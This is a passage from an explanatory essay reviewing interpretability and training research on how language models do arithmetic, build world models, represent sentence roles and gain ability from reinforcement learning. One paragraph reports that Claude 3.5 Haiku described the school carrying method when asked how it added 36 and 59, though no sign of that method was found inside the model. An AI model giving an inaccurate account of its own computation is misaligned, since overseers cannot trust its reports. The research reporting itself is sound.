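*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that introduces Anthropic's method, also looks at how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, which requires more than finding an earlier token. To compute 36 + 59, the model uses two paths at once.

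One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into one for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into one for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together produce the answer without carrying a 1.

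The last-digit path relies on a memorised addition table for one-digit numbers, which many people have memorised too. But the model uses this table for much more than sums written with a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add a duration to a starting time, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

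The model uses the same arithmetic for tables, citations and ordinary sums, which is hard to explain if it has a separate template for each kind of exercise. Rule learning is therefore a better description, although the rule includes a memorised table.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the usual school method, but they found no sign of it inside the model. People explain sums this way in text about arithmetic, so the model may well have filled in a template to produce its explanation. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what it computes.

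### A bag of heuristics or a clock?

Two studies of smaller, open models reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other. Both included Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the model with the large frequency gap in multiplication. Neither model had any training after pretraining, so whatever methods they use come from predicting text.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined single neurons in four models doing addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One neuron in Llama3-8B was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and it raised the scores of the answers in that range. Other neurons responded to properties such as whether the first number was even. Each neuron makes some answers slightly more likely, so none needs to determine the whole answer. Together, they should give 158 the highest total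 score.

The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic, and an automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one kind of heuristic. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. If several heuristics support each answer, that would explain why the model still solved many of the affected problems.

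Problems the model got wrong had as many relevant neurons as problems it got right, if not more, but those neurons raised the correct answer's score by slightly less in total. The heuristics also had gaps. For example, a neuron for even numbers stayed inactive for some even numbers. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually over training and already explained most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest checkpoint studied, so there was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

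Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something much more orderly. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number *a* by a straight-line component, which grows with *a*, and by its position on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line and a circle together make a helix. On the circle with T = 10, adding 1 moves a number 36 degrees, so its position depends only on its last digit. The number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180, where numbers ending in 5 lie. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 is the position of 95. The number 195 has the same position as 95 on all of these circles, but the straight-line component separates them.

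To test whether the models use this representation, the researchers gave them one sum and replaced the activations for its first number with those for another number. They measured how much this raised the score of the answer to the new sum. Then they repeated the test with activations rebuilt from the helix alone, and with a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size. These are the largest effects for GPT-J:

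| Task | Actual activations | Helix | Statistical summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| Subtracting 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Dividing by 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| Multiplying by 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |

The helix preserves most of what the models need for addition and subtraction. It does worse than the statistical summary on multiplication and division, so the models probably use other structure for those operations.

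In GPT-J, attention heads mainly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together at the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. This is the clock method that Nanda's team had found in a small network. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles. They suspect the model uses the same trigonometric formulas as the small network, and say the clock may be only one of several methods working together.

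The two studies' measurements are mostly compatible. One team described how models represent numbers, and the other described what single neurons do with them. A neuron that follows the T = 10 circle is active for every tenth number, so Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic about last digits. A neuron that follows the T = 2 circle would look like a heuristic for odd or even numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths also combine information about size with information about the last digit.

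The studies disagree about whether the parts form an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features, the wave patterns behind these circles, as only part of a larger collection of heuristics, and they argue that the models have no robust algorithm. They acknowledge that they defined the categories of heuristics themselves. A category such as "even numbers" could hide a wider pattern. The case for an algorithm is weakest at the most important step, where the model combines the two numbers.

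Accuracy doesn't settle the disagreement. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J was right 80.5 per cent of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 and Llama3.1-8B 98.0. A reliable algorithm would do better than GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but a noisy version of one might not. For addition, "rule learning" fits better than the alternatives if it includes approximate rules. For multiplication and division, a collection of narrow rules that sometimes fail seems closer to the evidence, which is somewhere between template filling and a general rule. These results apply only to models that process a number such as 226 as one token. A model that processes each digit separately must do at least part of the calculation differently.

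### A board that the model never saw

Sums have known answers and few possible methods. A more ambitious claim, which goes beyond arithmetic, is that models learn a representation of the world that the text describes, often called a world model. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this with the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs they enclose.

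Researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, it proposed an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. To test for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. On those games, the new version made illegal moves 0.02 per cent of the time.

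Probes could recover the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers altered its activations so that a disc appeared to have the other colour. Its predictions then largely matched the legal moves on the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the change. This worked even for arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce.

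The first successful probes were small neural networks, which left some doubt about how much they were computing themselves instead of reading from the network they probed. Simple linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white failed more than 20 per cent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes worked very well when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead. The colour to move changes every turn, so representing the board from the current player's side helps a network predict the next move.

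A 2024 analysis that Nikankin and colleagues discuss found that Othello-GPT also uses many heuristics, each covering a particular arrangement of discs. They note that such heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game. Othello-GPT has therefore learned rules that hold in new games, but not necessarily in the compact form of the game's official rules. Copying can't explain this, and template filling could explain it only with a very large set of small templates that all work on a shared representation of the board, which would be hard to distinguish from rule learning.

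### Good directions without a good map

Othello-GPT's success depended on what it had to predict and on the games it learned from. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, where the streets are less regular than an Othello board. The models became nearly perfect at giving valid directions between two junctions.

A model with a coherent map should also treat two taxis alike if they reach the same junction by different routes and are going to the same place, because any continuation that is valid for one is valid for the other. It should tell apart taxis at different junctions when they need different continuations. The models often failed both tests, even though nearly every turn they proposed was legal.

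The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional mistakes alone didn't seem to explain this, because a map reconstructed from correct routes with some added noise looked much more like Manhattan. The lack of an accurate map also made the models less reliable when streets were closed. Vafa told MIT News that accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent when the researchers closed just 1 per cent of the streets.

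Models trained on random walks through the city formed better maps than models trained on efficient routes. Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games did well on the researchers' tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Random walks and random games lead to situations that experts avoid, and a model has to represent those situations to predict what can follow.

In 2025, Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked a similar question about physics. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted new paths very accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet and used a search program to find a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program's formulas looked nothing like this and differed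 between samples of solar systems.

One fair objection is that the task didn't require Newton's law. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model could predict a path well by fitting a curve to a planet's earlier positions. The model may not have represented forces because it was never rewarded for doing so, and we can infer little from this about what it could learn from other data. But the result still supports the researchers' main point that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has found the law behind its data. This weakens the scaling optimists' argument that a model with a low enough loss must have captured whatever produced the text.

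In both cases, the models handled routes or orbits they hadn't seen, so they weren't only copying. The orbit model seems closest to template filling, since it could put new values into a familiar kind of curve but had no stable law to apply to forces. The taxi models are harder to classify. They had local rules about which turns were possible, but these rules didn't fit together well enough for the models to handle detours.

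### Who did what to whom

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a model that only added up the features of each word would represent them identically. To distinguish the two sentences, a model also has to represent which animal is the subject.

Symbolic accounts usually give each word a role. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argued that neural networks now show abilities that once counted as strong evidence for symbols in human minds, such as combining ideas and learning quickly. McCoy and colleagues proposed in 2026 that the networks may have developed something like symbols themselves. In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy, a linguist at Yale, likened this structure to a pointillist painting, whose pattern emerges only when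 the viewer steps back from the dots. The article doesn't name the study, but its description matches McCoy and colleagues' paper.

The hypothesis is that a network's activations for a sentence approximately follow the equation

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a list of numbers for a word, called the filler, and each r is a list for that word's role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. W and b stretch and shift the result without destroying its structure. For example, let cats be 2 and dogs be 5, and let the roles of subject and object be [1, 0] and [0, 1]. If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes [2, 0] + [0, 5] = [2, 5], while "dogs chase cats" becomes [5, 2].

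The researchers tested the equation on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They fitted the equation to the model's activations, then used it to replace the activations for the variable parts of the input at every layer. The model was still almost as accurate. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

The researchers then changed one part of the structure at a time. For example, the input −2 + 3 × −4 equals −14, and replacing the 3 with an 8 inside the model should produce −34. Changes of this kind worked 97.8 per cent of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from describing the object to describing the subject, and the model responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of change, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. Replacing a word usually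 worked even when they edited only the activations at that word. Moving a word to another role often required edits at other words too, so the model seems to spread information about structure across the sentence.

A model could still store a separate item for every pairing, such as "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object". To check, the researchers left some pairings out when fitting their equation, then tested whether it could predict the activations for them. If the pairings were separate items, the equation could at best match the leftover words and roles by chance, with a one-in-six chance of getting three right. It did much better than this on every task except arithmetic. The exception would fit the view that arithmetic relies on many narrow heuristics, but noise could also explain it.

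The editing experiments are more convincing than the replacement experiments. McCoy and colleagues supplied the roles through a parser written for each task, and assigning some roles, such as "second letter in the list that is the value of x", already requires some understanding of the input. They acknowledge that a good fit doesn't prove that the model has everything in their equation. They also describe how the model represents structure, but not how it builds that structure.

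They don't claim that the models are exact symbol systems either. The program that reconstructs sentences from full stops was 71 per cent accurate on complicated sentences when they gave it GPT-OSS's real activations, and 96 per cent accurate when they gave it the equation's version. They take this to mean that the model holds a noisy version of a symbolic structure and that the equation removes the noise. This may help explain why the rules found in McCoy's earlier cipher experiments seemed to work only some of the time.

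Another difficulty is that neural networks often fail to combine familiar words in new ways. In one experiment the paper cites, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when the word was the object. The researchers suggest that a network may develop this orderly structure only for combinations it has encountered. They withheld some pairings from their equation, but GPT-OSS had probably seen ordinary nouns in both positions many times. The evidence supports the idea that the model learns rules for organising familiar material, but it doesn't show that the model extends the same structure to unfamiliar combinations.

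A brain-imaging study suggests that language models are also limited in how they represent who did what to whom. Infobae's *Un estudio con resonancias cerebrales encontró que los chatbots de IA no* (2026) reports that Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences, some of which differed only in these roles. Eight language models represented sentences with swapped roles as more alike than people judged them to be. A model built to represent roles explicitly matched the brain data better than any of the eight.

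This is compatible with the results for GPT-OSS, because a model can record roles and use them when a task requires it, even if most of its representation of a sentence reflects which words are present. The GPT-OSS study tested whether roles are available, while the brain study compared whole representations and so measured how much roles contribute to them. The brain study's authors accept that language models can identify grammatical structure when asked.

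Models may also handle some parts of language without rules. The University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'* describes a study in which language models dealt with unfamiliar words mainly by analogy with stored examples. The study compared judgements instead of looking inside the models, so it can't identify the mechanism. Analogy is closer to template filling than to rule learning, but the study found that people also treat new words this way.

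## How much ability comes from training after pretraining?

After pretraining and usually some fine-tuning, developers train reasoning models such as o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving practice problems. Reasoning models have often done better than earlier models on altered problems and rare ciphers, so some of the ability that people attribute to pretraining data may come from this later stage. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

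### Learning from right and wrong answers

The method needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations with a known solution or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives each right attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. In a widely used version called GRPO, the size and direction of the change depend on

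weight = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where the group is all the attempts at one problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead of imitating other people's text, and it never sees a worked solution. For problems with checkable answers, this provides the signal of right and wrong that Sutton says language models lack. It also makes the model's behavior depend less on what is common in text. If a method appears in one attempt in fifty but usually works, training can make it the model's normal method, even if it was rare in the pretraining text.

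However, training can only reward what the model happens to write, and at the start that depends on its earlier training.

### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out whether reinforcement learning adds ability, researchers give the original model many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p,

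pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of its attempts will succeed at least once in 256 attempts about 99.4 per cent of the time.

Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it has a 60 per cent chance on 80 per cent of the problems and no chance on the rest. The share of problems it solves in one attempt rises from 2 to 48 per cent, but the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99.4 to 80 per cent. The trained model is far more useful, although it can solve fewer of the problems.

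Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how open models performed on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and were mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

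On AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A model can also reach the right number through bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to get lucky, so the researchers checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On school arithmetic, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck doesn't seem to explain the result, though the researchers could check only a handful of AIME problems.

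Reinforcement learning probably makes models worse at some problems because it samples only a few attempts at each one. If a model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time and training samples eight attempts, all eight will fail about 85 per cent of the time, so training rarely rewards the correct solution. Updates from other problems keep changing the model and may make it even less likely to find that solution.

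Developers fine-tuned a Qwen model on long solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. The resulting model beat the original at every number of attempts. So in this comparison, unlike learning from right and wrong answers, copying another model's working widened the range of problems the model could solve.

### Replies from longer training and less familiar tasks

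The best-known reply is *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, which argues that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before if the training runs long enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, describes the ProRL recipe as having more steps, a broad range of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model, a copy that keeps training from changing the model too much. The same account reports no such gain from a more ordinary recipe. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained one solved 19.

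Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, independently tested a later version, ProRL v2, and 19 other released models on mathematics and physics. Each of the 20 models, and the model it was trained from, answered every problem eight times under a token limit. Yang divided the change in accuracy into three parts:

- finishing, or reaching an answer before the tokens run out
- reliability, or being right more often among finished answers
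- reach, or solving problems that the original model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the reverse

Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four sets of problems. Of the 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, only five still counted after Yang sampled more answers or read the working. ProRL v2 improved on physics because it finished more of its answers.

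The original models could often match the trained ones if they were allowed more tokens. On problems where the trained models had done better with a limit of 4,000 tokens, they were right 68 per cent of the time and the original models 44 per cent. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the original models were right 80 per cent of the time.

Yang's original models had already learned to write long solutions, in many cases through distillation, so the results don't show how much further reinforcement learning could take a model that had only been pretrained. The definition of reach is also strict, because it excludes problems that the original model never solved but sometimes failed to finish. Including them raises ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points. Whether the increase is new ability depends partly on whether getting to the answer in time is a skill.

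Other experiments have found larger gains in the range of problems a model can solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to turn descriptions of what a program should do into conditions that a computer can check. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3 per cent of the test problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 85.7 per cent before. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version couldn't, and failed only one that the earlier version had solved. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the earlier version may have been able to solve some of the 33 with more attempts. But Yue's team had usually found the original model ahead by 256 attempts.

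The training objective may matter too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a modified objective raised pass@k above the original model's in most settings, even for large k, while GRPO didn't.

An overall score can also hide newly solved problems if the model starts failing others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during reinforcement learning, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Part of the gain may be chance, because a model with a 0.2 per cent success rate on a problem has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. A fair test would give the original model a second set of attempts as well.

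Comparisons based on few attempts are even weaker evidence that training adds new abilities. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information and treats the improvement as learning beyond what the original model knew, because two attempts by the trained model beat sixteen by the original. But training could produce the same result by raising the success rate from 6 to 40 per cent on questions the original could already sometimes answer. Sixteen attempts at 6 per cent succeed at least once 63 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for two attempts at 40 per cent.

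### Building shortcuts out of known steps

When researchers write all the training data themselves, they can tell whether a successful method was already in it. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a grammar in which certain strings of letters contract to a single letter. They pretrained a small transformer on chains of single expansions and contractions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning to reduce a long string to one letter, rewarding it only for a well-formed answer that ended on the right letter.

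The answer had to fit into 256 tokens. On the harder problems, contracting one piece at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts that combined steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" can contract directly to "a". The pretraining text contained only the single steps.

At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps, then began to combine them into valid shortcuts and reuse these shortcuts on other problems.

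The researchers also trained a version to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but levelled off, and many of its shortcuts broke the rules of the grammar. An attempt can reach the right letter despite an invalid step, and a model that imitates the attempt learns that step too. GRPO also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in them than in successful ones.

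They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, which had to simplify logical circuits. After fine-tuning on single steps, the model rarely solved problems that were too long for its token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that nobody had shown it and that training had never required. The shortcut reduces "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, because the part in brackets is always false.

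This is good evidence of rule learning, since the model applied its shortcuts to new variables. It is less clear how much the model's abilities grew. The problems were hard because of the token limit, and the original model might have solved many of them one step at a time with a higher limit.

### What written working contributes

Reasoning models are trained to write at length, but writing more doesn't help on every kind of task. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, built a collection of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple claims with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". They fine-tuned open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families to decide whether each statement was true, training one version of each model to write a proof first and another to answer directly. The training statements had proofs no longer than the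 median for their kind, and the test statements had longer ones.

Writing a proof usually helped on broad, shallow sets, which contain many different statements that each take relatively few steps. On narrow, deep sets, the models that answered directly did better. The deepest set used versions of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole must hold two pigeons), whose proofs can be extremely long. On this set, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly beat the one that wrote proofs by as much as 50 points.

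The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes, but they often kept writing without reaching an answer. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, suggests that writing a long proof dilutes the information a model needs. Statements in a narrow set also resemble one another, so a model may be able to judge them by their form without a proof. These models learned to write proofs by imitating examples, and the researchers warn that models trained by reinforcement learning may behave differently.

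A model can reach a correct answer through unsound working. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from one another. He contrasts the collapse reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* with reasoning models' gold-medal performances at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When Tong and colleagues checked their models' proofs by computer, they found that some correct answers came after invalid proofs.

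Rewarding only the final answer can encourage faulty reasoning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used arithmetic stories in which a program could check every step. When they rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, pass@1 on problems longer than those in training rose by 4 to 5 per cent, and the models made fewer structural errors in their solutions. Most tasks outside mathematics and programming have no program that can check each step.

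### Changing pretraining and later training together

Zhang, Neubig and Yue designed their experiment mainly to find out how the training stages depend on one another. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of these story problems, which took two to ten operations to solve. Then they trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths, and counted an answer as right only if the steps were right too.

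On problems of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue's team had found. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, provided the model practiced on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could occasionally solve. Practice on problems of 17 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved, worked less well. This is expected from the GRPO formula, because the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail.

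The result helps reconcile the two sides. Pretraining probably covers standard mathematics tests well, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to add beyond reliability. AuXSpec's task is less common, and the paper notes that prolonged reinforcement learning reportedly helps most where the starting model is weak.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the pretraining text and kept the reinforcement learning the same. Most of the text used one setting for the stories, such as animals in a zoo. A second setting, such as teachers in a school, appeared only in the simplest problems, with two operations. Half of the reinforcement learning problems used the second setting. When that setting made up none or only 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skill to it. When it made up 1 per cent, the model learned to solve problems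 of up to 20 operations in the second setting, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the arrangement of pretraining text matters as well as its amount. They pretrained two models on text in which contractions were equally common, but in one model's text, a contraction more often followed another contraction. That model developed shortcuts during reinforcement learning, while the other behaved much like a model that had seen fewer contractions.

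Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on real text in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning could raise the model's score on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, from about 2 to 18 per cent, though some runs from that stage did not improve at all.

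Reinforcement learning helped less on harder competition problems. Pretraining a model four times as large on the same text raised scores before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain between the two was no bigger. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain substantially bigger. Relevant data thus did more than model size to increase the gain, which complicates the finding that larger models are better at learning rare skills.

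Bansal and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when they applied it directly to a pretrained checkpoint. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the earlier fine-tuning causes the narrowing others have reported.

That can't be the whole explanation. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models and still found narrowing. It often appeared only after more than 32 attempts, so Bansal's team may have stopped too soon. AuXSpec's model had been fine-tuned first and still gained reach. The difference may depend more on how well the starting model already covers the task.

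Imitation also did well when the solutions were varied enough. The training problems came with about 23 worked solutions each. Fine-tuning on all of them gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning did, while fine-tuning on one solution per problem gave lower pass@1.

### Dividing the credit

These experiments make it hard to say what share of a model's ability comes from each stage. In Zhang's second experiment, the same reinforcement learning raised the score by almost nothing or by up to 60 points, depending on 1 per cent of the pretraining data. The gain depended on both stages, so a large improvement during reinforcement learning doesn't show that pretraining mattered less.

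Yue's and Yang's results give some support to claim 3, that mimicry is the core of what language models can do, because the trained models mostly used solutions that the original models could already produce. But an original model that is right in 2 per cent of its attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which 2 per cent. Reinforcement learning can turn occasional success into regular success, which is a large part of what people mean by dependability, without any new pretraining text. So even these results show that more data isn't the only way to get the benefit claim 1 describes.

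The shortcut experiments are harder to reconcile with claim 3. Only the single steps came from text. Training selected the shortcuts by rewarding right answers. A defender of the claim could call the shortcuts recombined patterns, but mimicry would then include something close to what Chollet said language models could hardly do.

Pretraining probably accounts for more of a model's ability at everyday tasks that have no checkable answer. Bansal's team tested their models on six general tests outside mathematics. Fine-tuning on worked mathematics solutions lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning on mathematics left it essentially unchanged. Commercial developers train much larger models on a far wider range of tasks, and they rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the same is true of their models.

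## Can models solve problems unlike any in their training data?

One argument for claim 3, which doesn't rely on experiments, is invalid even for a model that has had no training beyond pretraining. The argument is that because people wrote the training text and pretraining teaches a model to reproduce it, the model can never do more than people have already done.

### Predicting a writer can be harder than writing

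Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, as in "10,403, 101, 103". The writer only had to multiply 101 by 103. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor 10,403 to predict the rest, and factoring gets much harder than multiplying as the numbers grow. Yudkowsky uses a similar example, though he doesn't expect a language model to factor large numbers.

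Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. To predict a result that a scientist reports, a model has to foresee the outcome of an experiment that the scientist only had to run. Predicting a writer's slip takes detailed knowledge of the writer, who made it without trying. Yudkowsky cites Sutskever's view that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it.

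He also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Some commenters agreed that predicting the whole internet perfectly would be harder than being a person, but objected that no model does that and that a model can reach a respectable loss without factoring any numbers. Others replied that the argument needs only a weaker claim, that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model has reached human ability. This weaker claim is enough to defeat the argument from the training task.

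It doesn't show that any model will exceed human ability. The ability to factor numbers would lower the loss on only a tiny share of the text, so training may never produce it. The transformer that Vafa's team trained on planetary orbits predicted them well without learning the law of gravity.

Another commenter pointed out that the training task doesn't determine what kind of system it produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar argument, and adds that people predict their next sensation in the same sense that language models predict the next token. Neither description explains how the predictions are made.

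### A chess model that outplayed its sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a model can surpass its sources by imitating them. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from Lichess, a free chess site. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the rules or the board positions. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500 in games against Stockfish, a chess program.

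The models did so only when they nearly always played the move they had given the highest probability. Suppose, for example, that three players face the same three positions and each misses the best move in a different one. In every position, two of the three players then play the best move, so a model trained on their games learns to give that move a probability of 2/3 and the mistake 1/3. If the model chooses at random in those proportions, it is right two-thirds of the time, the same as each player, but it is right every time if it always chooses the more probable move.

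A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly a model favours its most probable option. In the usual definition, the chance of choosing option i is

p_i^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + p_2^(1/T) + …)

where the p's are the probabilities the model has learned. In the example, the chance of playing the best move is 67 per cent at a temperature of 1, 80 per cent at 0.5 and 99.9 per cent at 0.1. The chess models needed a temperature close to zero. The researchers proved that at a temperature of 1, a model that perfectly matches the mix of its players can't beat the best of them, provided that every player is equally represented in every position.

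The best move can be the most common choice even when most players choose another. Suppose one player in three understands a position with 30 legal moves, and the other two choose at random. The best move gets a probability of about 36 per cent and each of the others about 2 per cent. If different players understand different positions, the model can combine their knowledge and play well in all of them.

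Averaging doesn't help when the players all choose the same bad move, because the model learns that move, or when none of them ever finds the best move, because the model then has no examples of it to amplify. This may be why a third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but that a player rated 1500 isn't like one rated 2000 with extra errors. In positions common enough to compare, moves were less varied in the third dataset, which fits this explanation, though three datasets aren't enough to establish it.

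Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence of new abstract reasoning or of solutions beyond a human expert. The model had to generalise, because most chess positions after about the first 15 moves are unique. But its advantage over the players it learned from came from removing errors, mostly in a small number of positions where weaker players tend to blunder. A system that only mimics people can therefore outperform all the people it mimics, so outperforming them isn't enough to show that a model can solve a new kind of problem.

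### Chollet's forecast and his condition

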